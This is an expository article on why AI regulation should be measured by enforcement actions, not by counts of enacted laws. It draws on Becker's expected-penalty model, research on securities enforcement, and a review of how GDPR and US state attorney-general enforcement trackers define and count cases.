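# Measuring AI regulation by enforcement actions rather than enacted rules

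## Counting rules and counting enforcement

AI regulation consists of the legal obligations that governments place on people who build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some of these obligations come from statutes written for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but many come from older laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and credit that apply to AI products as they do to any others. The usual way to compare regulation across countries or track its growth is to count laws passed, bills introduced and strategies published. The alternative is to count the times authorities demand information from particular companies, investigate them, sue them, obtain orders against them or fine them.

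Counting rules and counting enforcement actions can rank two jurisdictions in opposite order. One legislature can pass ten AI laws that no official ever uses, while a regulator elsewhere forces a company to delete a model under a statute that predates electronic computers.

### Four stages of a rule

A rule is *enacted* once a legislature or another competent body has adopted it. It is *applicable* once its start date has passed and the people it addresses must obey it. It is *enforceable* once some authority has the power to investigate and punish breaches. It is *enforced* only when that authority takes an enforcement action, which is a recorded step against a named party and can be anything from a request for information to a fine.

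Suppose that in March 2025 a parliament adopts a duty to label AI-generated images, starting in January 2026, but the ministry in charge cannot issue fines until August 2026. Between January and August, a company that ignores the duty breaks the law, but the ministry cannot fine it. Even once it has that power, the ministry might not contact any company for a decade. A count of AI laws rises by one in March 2025 and does not reflect any of these later differences in enforcement.

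Enacted laws can stall before they become applicable or enforceable. Colorado's governor signed an act against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, housing and medical care in May 2024. The following year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), state legislators tried to narrow the act and ended up delaying its key compliance dates to mid-2026, so its main duties bound nobody for two years after it was signed. Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 2025, and the government may request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose noncompliance. But Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the act contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. The act is therefore applicable, but without a sanction it is not enforceable in the sense used here.

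### Counts, databases and scores

The best-known count of AI laws appears in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The 2026 edition, which covers the G20 group of large economies, found no AI-related laws there in 2016. Over the decade to 2025, the United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9. American states separately enacted 150 AI-related bills in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. California has enacted 62 since 2016. Federal regulations on AI rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025.

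The G20 figures come from the Digital Policy Alert database. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes a method that starts with automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", followed by AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks. Each law counts once, however many AI provisions it contains. The test for American states is blunter, since a bill counts only if its final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence".

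China scores one in the ranking, although Prabhakar and colleagues list four binding sets of Chinese rules written for AI or algorithms, on recommendation systems (in effect since 2022), deepfakes and similar synthetic media (2023), generative AI services (2023) and the labelling of synthetic content (2025). Government bodies issued these as administrative measures, which is presumably why a count of legislation leaves them out. The European Union, whose AI Act is the most ambitious AI statute anywhere, does not appear because the ranking lists only countries. The count of American federal regulations can be high even when the government is dismantling its AI rules. The President's office issued 28 of the 58 in 2025, and the examples that Stanford HAI highlights include an order to remove regulatory barriers to AI, an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and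 an export rule that the government rescinded in May 2025.

Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance, and that one major law can carry more "enforcement weight" than dozens of narrow ones. It also changed its method for 2026, so the new totals are not directly comparable with those in earlier editions.

Policy databases cover more than the AI Index does, including strategies, guidance and voluntary codes. The OECD hosts one with 89 state profiles, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP runs another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) observes that such inventories record which instruments exist and their status, but often not which duties they impose, on whom, or with what legal force. The study looked for individual provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation,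 prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of those areas, and an inventory of instruments would have made the jurisdictions look well covered. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had any power to act on their findings.

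Scoring schemes are meant to improve on rule counts by grading the content of the law, including how enforceable it looks. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) sorts AI rules by eleven features. One is enforcement, which includes audits, reporting duties and the choice of agency. Another is sanctions, meaning whether the text provides for fines, criminal charges or injunctions. The study applied these features to five frameworks. By the time it appeared, President Trump had revoked the American one and the Canadian one had stalled in parliament, so its entries for fines and audits in those two cases describe powers that nobody can now use.

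The framework that Prabhakar and colleagues published in August 2026 is the most detailed scheme of this type. An evaluator collects a country's official AI instruments as they stood on a fixed date and scores them from 1 to 5 on a long list of sub-criteria, citing a provision for each score. The sub-criteria are grouped under 25 criteria in five categories. One criterion, enforceability, covers whether the requirements are technically feasible, whether the policy sets up monitoring, whether it specifies penalties, and what legal status it has. On penalties, a policy that names none gets a 1, and a 5 requires "comprehensive enforcement mechanisms with a range of penalties", including provisions for serious violations. The score does not depend on whether any company has ever paid a penalty, so two countries with identical statutes get identical scores even if one regulator fines twenty firms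 a year and the other has never opened an investigation.

Penalties also weigh little in the total. Each category counts for a fifth of the overall score, enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, and the penalty question is one of four within enforceability. Its weight is therefore

1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120.

A country that moves from no penalties to the full range gains four points on that question, which raises its overall score by 4/120, or about 0.03 on a five-point scale. Penalty clauses also earn some credit under incentives and in the mark for legal status, but the order of magnitude stays the same. Because the effect on the total is so small, Prabhakar and colleagues' advice to start from the category results instead is sensible.

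They acknowledge these limits. To illustrate the legal-status mark, they give the EU and South Korean AI statutes a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2, but add that such marks don't measure enforcement. They write that a well-drafted law can score highly while its regulator barely enforces it, and they leave the comparison of scores with actual enforcement to later research. Some broader indices do collect a little evidence of practice. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions, combines evidence about implementation with evidence about policy. But it reports on responsible AI in general, so it is hard to infer from it what happens to a company that breaks a particular rule.

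### Law in books and law in action

Legal scholars call the gap between a rule and what officials do with it the gap between "law in books" and "law in action", after Roscoe Pound's 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action". Decoux translates the article into French and explains its argument in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*.

Pound opens with a scene from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* in which Tom Sawyer and Huck try to free Jim by digging under the cabin that holds him. Huck wants to use some old picks, but Tom has read that prisoners always dig with knives. They dig with knives until about midnight, getting blisters and making very little progress. Tom then throws his knife away and asks Huck for a knife. Huck offers his own, Tom throws that away too, and Huck eventually understands and hands him a pick. Pound thought lawyers, like Tom, kept the official rule in place,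 did something more workable, and went on calling it by the old name.

Pound blamed the gap on three things: a legal profession cut off from the social sciences, legislation too rigid to adapt, and administrative machinery that was slow, complicated and expensive. He spent most of the article on the profession and only a few sentences on the machinery. Most of his examples concern courts that bend a statute to reach the result they want. With AI, the usual gap is that nobody has yet applied the rule to anyone, and the administrative machinery is the more likely cause. Decoux notes that people now invoke the article more for its title than for its content, and those who count enforcement actions arguably do the same. But they share one aim with Pound's wider programme, which he called sociological jurisprudence. Both try to study how legal institutions affect society, as well as the doctrines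 those institutions announce.

### Who acts, and under which laws

Four kinds of enforcer matter most for AI developers in the United States and the European Union.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency for consumer protection and competition. It relies mainly on the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but it also enforces narrower statutes such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes how the FTC has applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in its guidance, to AI systems that deny people credit, housing or jobs.

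A state attorney general (AG) is a US state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under that state's law. AGs rely mainly on their state's general consumer-protection law, but also use state privacy statutes and a growing number of state AI acts.

Data protection authorities (DPAs) are the national regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law adopted in 2016. They can regulate AI because developers collect personal data to train models and users type personal data into them. DPAs can fine a company and also ban it from using data in a particular way.

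The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, it supervises providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the act's term for models that can perform many different tasks, such as those that run chatbots. It shares enforcement of the act with national authorities. The act's duties take effect on different dates.

Only the AI Office relies mainly on a law written for AI. The GDPR does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and the FTC Act was passed in 1914, before the term existed, so a keyword search for AI legislation finds neither. A count of AI laws therefore includes rules that nobody enforces and leaves out laws that authorities can already use.

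### What each measure is for

An enforcement measure is meant to estimate a company's expected penalty for breaking a rule, which is the probability of enforcement multiplied by the size of the penalty. A raw count of cases is not enough to estimate this, since thirty actions would be a lot for forty violations but very few for forty thousand. An enforcement rate therefore divides the number of actions by the number of violations, complaints or firms that could have led to one. The actions also need to be weighted by severity, because an order to delete a model is much more serious than a letter asking for documents.

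Some disputes about AI policy depend on whether rules are enforced, and legal texts cannot settle them. Schwab and colleagues set out to test the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that the AI Act has faltered, partly because enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile. Their map of provisions is good evidence of which duties exist, but it offers little evidence of whether anyone will dare to enforce them. Whether Leicht is right about enforcement depends on what the AI Office and the Commission do.

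There is still a fair argument for counting rules, because rules change conduct before anyone brings a case. A company's lawyers read a new statute, and its engineers change the product before the statute takes effect. If everyone complied, there would be no violations to pursue, and an enforcement count would be zero, just as it would if the regulator did nothing. The GDPR is the usual example. Schwab and colleagues relate an argument that firms rebuilt their data pipelines, consent systems and storage to meet European standards, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. This only partly supports counting rules, because the argument as they relate it does not separate changes made before the first fines from changes made after. The GDPR also came with large fines, so firms may have been responding to the enforcement they expected and not to the text alone.

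By the same argument, we might expect less from AI rules, because a developer can sell one trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, supplying full documentation in Europe and the minimum elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite a counterargument from work on the EU's code of practice for GPAI models: the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If that is right, an enacted duty or even a voluntary code could change a model worldwide without a single enforcement case. Both positions are still predictions.

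Rules are also far easier to observe than enforcement. Governments publish their statutes, and two researchers using the same search terms should arrive at roughly the same total. Evidence about enforcement often stays inside agencies and companies, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that China makes such information more public in some sectors than in others. A regulator that settles matters by telephone may look less active than one that announces every warning letter. A law whose penalties took effect last month has no enforcement record yet, so researchers can measure only its text, its start dates and its regulator's budget.

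## From a violation to an expected penalty

A company that breaks a rule pays a fine only after a long series of steps, and most violations don't get through all of them. Someone first has to notice the violation, perhaps a user who complains, a journalist or the regulator's own staff. The regulator then has to decide that the matter deserves an investigation. After that, it can close the file, take an informal action such as a warning letter, or open a formal proceeding, which for a US state attorney general usually means a lawsuit and for a European data protection authority an administrative case. If the proceeding ends in a sanction, the company can appeal, and a court can annul or reduce the sanction. The authority still has to collect any fine. If the sanction is an order to delete data or a model, the company has to comply, which is harder to check than a payment.

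### Becker's formula

The standard way to calculate an expected penalty from such a sequence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it is reasonable to extend it to companies that break AI rules.

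Let Y be the offender's gain, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the function that turns money into satisfaction, which economists call utility. The expected utility of the offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average amount of money, so the expression reduces to Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty. The offence is profitable on average if Y is larger than pf.

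Becker measured p as the share of all offences that end in a conviction, which packs detection, arrest and trial into one number. For regulators it is more useful to unpack p, because violations can drop out at any stage and the remedies differ. Appeal and payment also need stages of their own. That gives

expected penalty = P(detected) × P(pursued | detected) × P(sanctioned | pursued) × P(upheld | sanctioned) × P(paid | upheld) × average fine paid.

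The vertical bar means "given", so P(pursued | detected) is the share of detected violations that the regulator pursues. "Pursued" covers both the investigation and the formal proceeding, though with good enough data one would separate them.

In an invented example, companies commit 1,000 violations of an AI rule. The law allows fines of up to 15 million euros, and the average fine is 5 million.

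| Stage | Share that gets this far from the stage before | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | – | 1,000 |
| Detected | 10% | 100 |
| Pursued | 20% | 20 |
| Sanctioned | 50% | 10 |
| Upheld on appeal | 60% | 6 |
| Fine paid | 50% | 3 |

Three fines of 5 million euros total 15 million, which over 1,000 violations is an expected penalty of 15,000 euros each, or one-thousandth of the statutory maximum. None of the five percentages looks alarming by itself, but together they mean that only 0.3 percent of violations lead to a paid fine. Someone following the regulator's press releases would have seen ten fines worth 50 million euros and might have thought enforcement was fairly strict.

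Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, doubling any one of them doubles the expected penalty. It would rise to 30,000 euros either if the regulator detected 20 percent of violations or if every company whose fine survived appeal paid it. Collecting three more fines would probably cost the regulator much less than finding another hundred violations.

The average fine has to be the average of what companies end up paying, not of what the regulator announces. Suppose the ten fines in the example are four of 11 million euros and six of 1 million, which still average 5 million. If the courts annul all four large fines and half of the small ones go unpaid, the expected penalty is 3,000 euros. If the three fines that companies pay are all large, it is 33,000 euros. The table is the same in both cases. Companies have the most reason to appeal large fines, so an estimate based on announced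 fines will often be too high.

### Rare but large penalties

In Becker's model, a larger fine can substitute for a higher chance of being caught. Catching more offenders costs money for police and courts, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. Becker suggested that this saving helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. A legislature that writes a large maximum fine into an AI law but gives the regulator only a handful of staff makes a similar saving, intentionally or not.

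Raising f can increase the expected penalty only so far. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe, in which case a higher f lowers p. The statutory maximum also caps f. Even if all three paid fines in the example were at the maximum of 15 million euros, the expected penalty would be only 45,000 euros. For the expected penalty to exceed a gain of 1 million euros, a company's chance of paying the maximum would have to be more than 1 in 15, but its chance of paying any fine in the example is 3 in 1,000.

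The product pf also leaves out attitudes to risk. A guaranteed fee of 15,000 euros and a 0.3 percent chance of a 5 million euro fine have the same expected value, but the fine could bankrupt a start-up. In Becker's model, offenders who dislike risk respond more to a percentage increase in the punishment than to the same percentage increase in its probability, while offenders who like risk respond more to the probability. He cited estimates for seven felonies in US states, and the probability usually had the larger effect. Those felonies ranged from car theft to murder, so the estimates are weak evidence about how AI developers react.

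Fines are only part of what enforcement costs a company. Becker pointed out that his model could include arrests and trials that end without a conviction. In regulation, the equivalent is an investigation that ends without a sanction. If each of the 20 pursued cases costs the company 300,000 euros in legal work, that adds 6,000 euros per violation, even though half of these cases end without a sanction.

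Orders also need a monetary value. Becker converted prison terms into money by adding up lost earnings and the value of lost freedom, and observed that the same sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside. A model deletion order can be valued in much the same way, by adding the cost of training a replacement to the revenue lost in the meantime. The total might be trivial for an abandoned experiment and enormous for a main product. If one in 1,000 violations led to such an order, and the order cost the developer 20 million euros, it would add 20,000 euros to the expected penalty, more than all the fines in the example combined.

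### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Researchers rarely know all of these probabilities. Detection is the hardest to estimate, since nobody has a list of undetected violations. Researchers therefore tend to use related measures instead. *Input measures* cover what a government gives its regulator, mainly staff and budget. *Output measures* cover what the regulator does, such as the investigations it opens and the fines it imposes. *Outcome measures* cover whether companies comply, which is the purpose of the law but also the hardest of the three to observe. Researchers have often used the powers written into a statute as a stand-in for enforcement, although these are not inputs, outputs or outcomes.

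Securities regulation, the body of law that protects people who buy shares and bonds, shows why the choice of measure matters. There was a long dispute over whether public enforcement works, and the answer changed when researchers changed the measure. Public enforcement means action by a government authority. The alternative is private enforcement, in which companies must disclose information and investors can sue if it is false or incomplete.

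La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, scored the rules. They asked one lawyer in each of 49 countries to answer a questionnaire about the law on public share offerings as it stood in December 2000, and turned the answers into scores from 0 to 1. The score for public enforcement was the average of five parts:

- the regulator's independence, and whether it supervises only securities markets
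- its power to write rules
- its power to demand documents and testimony
- the orders that authorities can give to companies, their distributors and their accountants
- the criminal penalties available

The score did not depend on whether the regulator had ever used these powers. The United States got 0.90, Ecuador 0.55, Germany 0.22 and Japan exactly zero.

La Porta and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how these scores varied with seven measures of stock market development, including the market's size relative to GDP, the number of listed firms and the money that newly listed firms raised. They controlled for income per person, the efficiency of the courts and shareholders' rights under company law. Stronger disclosure duties were associated with more developed markets on all seven measures, but stronger public enforcement was on only two. An increase in the disclosure score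 from roughly the Dutch to the American level was associated with a rise of 0.27 in the ratio of outside investors' shareholdings to GDP, and the corresponding figure for public enforcement was 0.15. In regressions that included disclosure, liability rules and public enforcement together, disclosure was always statistically significant and public enforcement never was. They concluded that public enforcement plays "a modest role at best".

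The finding influenced policy advice from the World Bank, which said that private monitoring and enforcement did more than public enforcement to develop banking and securities markets. But in an earlier draft with the same title, from October 2002, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2002) had reported that public enforcement did benefit securities markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies.

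Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, kept the general method but measured public enforcement by the regulator's budget relative to GDP and its staff relative to population, rather than by its formal powers. Most of the data were from 2005, and the main samples covered 34 countries for budgets and 38 for staff. The differences between countries were large. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, while Spain, with a comparable GDP, had just over eight.

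Countries often scored above average on formal powers but below average on resources, or the reverse. France scored 0.77 on the earlier index of formal powers, well above average, but its regulator's budget was $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, about a third of the mean. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. Jackson and Roe also found that two leading indices of formal powers had a correlation of −0.11 with each other. Both indices are supposed to measure the strength of public enforcement, so the lack of correlation suggests that at least one of them is probably measuring something else.

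The new measure reversed the result. In regressions on four measures of market size and activity, the resource measures were significant in 14 of their 16 appearances, and the formal index in 3 of 12. An increase of one standard deviation in the regulator's budget was associated with a near doubling of stock market value relative to GDP in an average country. The equivalent increase in the disclosure score was associated with a rise of less than 20 percent.

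There are reasons not to take these magnitudes at face value. The samples were small, and a few financial centres such as Hong Kong had both large markets and very well-funded regulators. When Jackson and Roe reduced the influence of extreme values, their resource measures were significant in 71 percent of regressions with one technique and 50 percent with another, compared with 54 and 63 percent for disclosure. So the evidence supports treating public enforcement and disclosure as roughly equal, but not ranking public enforcement first. The data had errors too. Nigeria's reported budget was four times the American one relative to GDP, and Jackson and Roe suspected something like a misplaced decimal point. (Their results became stronger without it.)

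A correlation across countries also cannot show that better-funded regulators cause larger markets, since governments with large markets have more reason to fund regulators. Jackson and Roe thought causation ran both ways. As evidence that market size alone does not explain funding, they noted that Congress cut the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) funding while the stock market did well in the 1990s and raised its budget after the Enron scandals.

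Later work has examined single regulators. In *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014) followed the SEC from shortly after the Second World War to 2010. They found that increases in its resources (an input) led to more activity by the agency (an output) and better compliance by firms (an outcome). This finding is more relevant to AI regulators than findings about the size of stock markets. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Howell Jackson and the legal scholar Jeffery Zhang go further and write that research with better data has now established that causality runs from enforcement to market outcomes. Jackson is not a neutral judge, since he took part in the dispute, but the studies he and Zhang rely on do use stronger methods than the original cross-country comparisons.

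### Why not just count the cases?

Jackson and Roe considered using output measures, such as counts of cases or fines, but decided against it. Many countries had no such data. Where data existed, a low count could mean either deterrence or inaction, and counts would have understated enforcement in Britain and Japan, which relied heavily on informal discussion and guidance. Japan's score of zero on the index of formal powers suggests that scoring statutes can understate enforcement in much the same way.

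But measures of inputs, such as budgets, miss differences in enforcement that appear in outputs, such as sanctions. Coffee (2007), in *Law and the Market*, argued that the United States is an outlier in how intensely it enforces securities law, and that this shows up more clearly in the sanctions its authorities impose than in their budgets. Jackson and Roe accepted part of this point, noting that the American and British regulators had similar levels of resources but that the American one imposed more public sanctions. A budget can also fund political appointees who do very little, and a small agency that chooses its cases well can deter violations across a whole industry.

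Coffee also criticized simple case counts. He later examined ten years of SEC settlements and advised the agency to "stop issuing parking tickets for pennies" and pursue bigger targets, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Coffee to SEC*. A regulator can increase the number of sanctions by choosing easy cases against small firms, but the average fine may fall by enough to cancel the effect on the expected penalty. Jackson and Roe themselves ended up asking for detailed output data on cases prosecuted per year, the sanctions and monetary penalties in them, and criminal convictions.

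### Applying this to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that formal powers are a poor guide to enforcement. France's securities regulator would have scored well on a scheme like that of Prabhakar and colleagues, despite its small budget. Input measures can also give a rough upper limit on enforcement before the first case under a new law. If a regulator has four investigators and a serious investigation occupies two of them for a year, it can finish about two investigations a year, whatever fines the statute allows.

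Staff and budget are harder to compare for AI than for securities, though, because most of the authorities that can act against AI developers also do other work. A data protection authority's budget, for example, also pays for handling complaints about hospital records and security cameras. Jackson and Roe had a milder version of this problem with agencies that supervised banks and insurers as well as securities markets. For some of these, they estimated the securities share from the typical split in other countries. A typical split for AI would be hard to find, since the relevant work may be a few people's part-time job. GDP and population are also questionable denominators, since the number of AI companies a regulator has to supervise depends only loosely on either. The number of regulated firms would be better where it is known.

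Measuring outcomes is a bigger problem. Researchers on securities could at least agree that a large, active stock market was a plausible sign of investor protection. AI has no equivalent measure, and the size of a country's AI industry is unsuitable because an industry can grow by ignoring the rules. Jackson and Zhang describe a similar difficulty with cryptocurrencies, for which many of the standard measures are not well defined. They add that a price might drop after an enforcement action because investors expect less exploitation of buyers, not because the authorities have destroyed anything of value. A fall in an AI company's share price after a fine is ambiguous in the same way.

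When violations grow quickly, dividing a year's fines by the same year's violations understates the enforcement rate. Suppose violations double every year, from 1,000 in 2024 to 4,000 in 2026, and cases take two years. The three fines that companies pay in 2026 are then for violations from 2024, so the correct rate is 3 in 1,000. Dividing by the violations of 2026 gives 3 in 4,000 and cuts the apparent expected penalty from 15,000 euros to 3,750. Tracking each year's violations until any resulting cases close avoids this error, but the figure is years old by the time it is available.

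Finally, the formula treats probabilities as frequencies, which requires many similar cases. That may be reasonable for the thousands of firms that use AI to screen job applicants. It is much less reasonable for the few companies that train the most capable models, because their expected penalty depends mostly on whether a particular authority is willing to pursue a particular company. Estimating that penalty means forecasting the authority's decision, and past case counts should be only one input to the forecast.

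## What the datasets of enforcement actions record

Researchers who count enforcement actions mostly depend on trackers, lists that law firms, think tanks and campaign groups maintain for their own purposes. Authorities publish many of their decisions, but seldom in one place. Ruohonen and Hjerppe noted in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) that the EU had no common database of national GDPR decisions, and private trackers still fill that gap.

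### Who keeps the lists

Seven sources are the most useful for AI, though none covers only AI. The law firm CMS runs the GDPR Enforcement Tracker and explains its rules in *Methodology & Contacts* (2026). Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, keeps a dataset on US state attorneys general, which it also uses to advise clients. The privacy group noyb, which brings complaints against companies, built *GDPRhub* for its own research and later opened it to the public. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, tracks EU enforcement against the biggest technology companies. Digital Policy Alert, which supplies the data for the AI Index's count of G20 laws, belongs to the St. Gallen Endowment, a Swiss non-profit, according to its page *Our Story*.

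Two reports complete the list. *State Attorneys General & Privacy*, which Bernstein and Frascella wrote for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), covers 2020 to 2024. EPIC is an advocacy group that takes no money from governments or corporate foundations. *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025*, which Francis, Hales and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, covers only 2025.

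A compiler's interests could affect what it counts as enforcement, even if every row in its dataset is true. Troutman defends companies against attorneys general, so it benefits if clients think enforcement is rising, and it calls one multistate AI action a "thunderclap". EPIC campaigns for more enforcement.

The table below refers to two more EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms handle content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates the market power of "gatekeepers" such as Alphabet.

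| Source | One row is | Laws and firms covered | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | one procedural step | GDPR, DSA, DMA and AI Act; only gatekeepers and very large platforms and search engines | weekly, in principle |
| CMS | one public fine | GDPR; any organisation in the EU or UK | running database, yearly report |
| noyb | one decision by an authority or court | GDPR; any organisation | daily monitoring |
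| Digital Policy Alert | one event, grouped under a policy change | digital policy of all kinds in over 60 jurisdictions | daily |
| Troutman | one "enforcement activity" | state privacy, cybersecurity and AI enforcement; any target | every few months |
| Bernstein and Frascella | three alternative units | privacy-related actions by state AGs against companies | none; ends in December 2024 |
| Francis and colleagues | one public action | mainly state privacy laws | occasional reviews |

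### What one row is

The Centre for Future Generations has the most detailed scheme for classifying enforcement actions. Its *Methodology* divides them into three classes. *Official proceedings* are formal steps in which the company has a right to be heard, such as opening a case or issuing preliminary findings. *Informal actions* include requests for information and orders to retain documents. *Court cases* include applications to the EU courts, judgments, and the non-binding opinions that advocates general write for the Court of Justice.

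How an action is classified depends partly on its timing. If the European Commission requests information before it opens proceedings, the request counts as an informal action, but an identical request sent afterwards counts under official proceedings. A fall in informal actions could therefore mean that the Commission has become stricter by opening proceedings sooner.

Each row also has fields for the company, the service, the legal type of the step, the law and articles, the alleged violation, the authority, the jurisdiction, the publication date, the status, the case number and the press release. Rows that belong to the same case share an extra identifier, so users can count either steps or cases. The dataset tags fines but has no separate field for their size. The status describes only the step, so a retention order counts as closed once its deadline has passed, even if the investigation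 continues.

The tracker's main limit for AI is its choice of firms. It excludes AI developers that run no designated platform or gatekeeper service, even if the AI Office acts against them. It is also hard to tell how current the data are. The front page, *Enforcement Tracker*, lists a schedule of updates every Monday but gives 31 December 2025 as the date of the last one, while the think tank's website gives 15 September 2026. The front page also includes the AI Act among the laws covered, but the methodology still describes adding it as a future step. If a user finds no AI Act rows, there may have been no enforcement, the action may have involved a firm outside the scope, or nobody may have entered it yet.

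CMS covers more organisations but records less about each. Its tracker contains only fines, so it omits a case in which a data protection authority bans a company from using personal data but does not fine it. As of 1 March 2026 the tracker held 3,062 fines, but CMS used only 2,685 of them for the figures in its annual report. In the other 377 cases, the authority had withheld the organisation's name, the amount of the fine or the sector.

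noyb's GDPRhub takes in decisions by both authorities and courts, so an order without a fine can appear there, and so can the judgment that later overturns it. Anyone can edit it, which helps with coverage but makes consistent coding harder.

All of the European lists reflect the publishing habits of the authorities they follow. Ruohonen and Hjerppe started with a law firm's archive of GDPR cases and kept those with usable data and a formal document from the authority. They merged cases that shared a decision and dropped scanned files that their software could not read. The remaining 294 cases were about 73 percent of the archive. Spain supplied many of them, Germany probably too few, and Portugal's scanned decisions were left out entirely. Differences between countries in that sample therefore partly reflect differences in document format.

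Digital Policy Alert is the broadest of these datasets. It records over 16,000 policy changes since 2021, and every entry goes through a two-step review against an official source. In *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (2025), Fritz and Giardini describe two units of analysis, the "intervention" and the "event". An intervention is roughly one policy or case, and events are the stages it passes through. One filtered view of the *Activity Tracker* contains "6 events advancing 4 policy or regulatory changes", so its total is six or four depending on the unit. The four changes include an IMF paper on crypto assets and a Korean cooperation agreement. Laws, declarations and enforcement share one database, so anyone who wants only enforcement has to filter for it.

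Bernstein and Frascella published three counts that use different units. "Total Actions" counts every state's participation separately and includes letters and public investigations. "Individual Cases" counts each lawsuit or settlement once. The third count also merges separate cases against the same defendant for very similar misconduct. If fifty states join one lawsuit, the counts are 50, 1 and 1. If two states file separate lawsuits against the same defendant over very similar misconduct, the counts are 2, 2 and 1.

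For 2020 to 2024 the three totals are 2,328, 222 and 162. The order of the categories also differs between counts. Unwanted calls and texts come first among total actions, at 39 percent, but data breaches are ahead of them in the other two counts. In the category closest to AI, "Algorithms & Automated Systems", the figures are 58, 6 and 6, so it would be accurate to report either 58 state actions on automated systems or six cases.

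### Which cases count as AI

The six cases are probably an undercount. Bernstein and Frascella put each action in a single category by its main alleged harm. Several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for helping landlords fix prices through an algorithm. Because the legal claims were about competition, Bernstein and Frascella classified these lawsuits as antitrust.

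Troutman also gives each row one top-level category, which creates the same difficulty for cases that only partly involve AI. In June 2025 Utah sued the company behind Snapchat. According to Francis and colleagues, the complaint covers addictive design, drug sales, children's data, and the collection of location and biometric data through the My AI chatbot. A tracker with exclusive categories can list this as an AI case or a privacy case but not both, so it loses information either way.

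Tags avoid that choice but can be applied too broadly. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general and three from US territories wrote to technology companies about intimate images shared without consent. Digital Policy Alert tags the entry with AI development, search services and payment services, among other activities. A search on AI can reasonably include this entry, but a count of enforcement against AI developers should not weight it the same as a lawsuit against one.

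The definition of AI also affects which cases a dataset includes. *Tech companies hit by $3.5B AI-related fines* (2026), published by the software company Surfshark, lists ten AI-related penalties, six of which concern facial images or voice recordings. Including those six is reasonable because the companies used the data to build recognition systems, but a researcher interested only in chatbots and image generators would start with the other four.

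### Guidance, sweeps and cure notices

Troutman counts three things as enforcement activities: investigations and actions, "sweeps" of a whole industry, and statements of a regulator's priorities. It lists twelve AI activities for January to April 2026. Only four target a particular company, so the total falls to four if an enforcement action is defined as a recorded step against a named party. Of the other eight, seven are guidance or policy statements by Oregon, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Arkansas, and one is a letter from 42 attorneys general to Congress.

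Guidance can still affect companies, because it shows them what an attorney general might sue over. But it costs an office far less than a lawsuit, and the office may never follow up on it. Troutman describes AI as its fastest-growing enforcement category, but part of that growth is guidance rather than enforcement.

Counting every participating state has a much larger effect in the other direction. Troutman's list gives the four AI actions against companies 1, 1, 36 and 57 participating states or territories. Under the "Total Actions" rule they would come to 95. (The figure of 57 is one more than the number of attorneys general that Bernstein and Frascella count in the whole country, so there may be a small error or an extra agency in it.)

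Letters to companies fall between guidance and lawsuits. Bernstein and Frascella included a letter only if it went to a named company and invoked the attorney general's legal authority, and left out letters closer to advocacy. Digital Policy Alert codes the August 2025 letters about intimate images as the announcement of an investigation, although its own summary describes the letters as noting the companies' responsibility.

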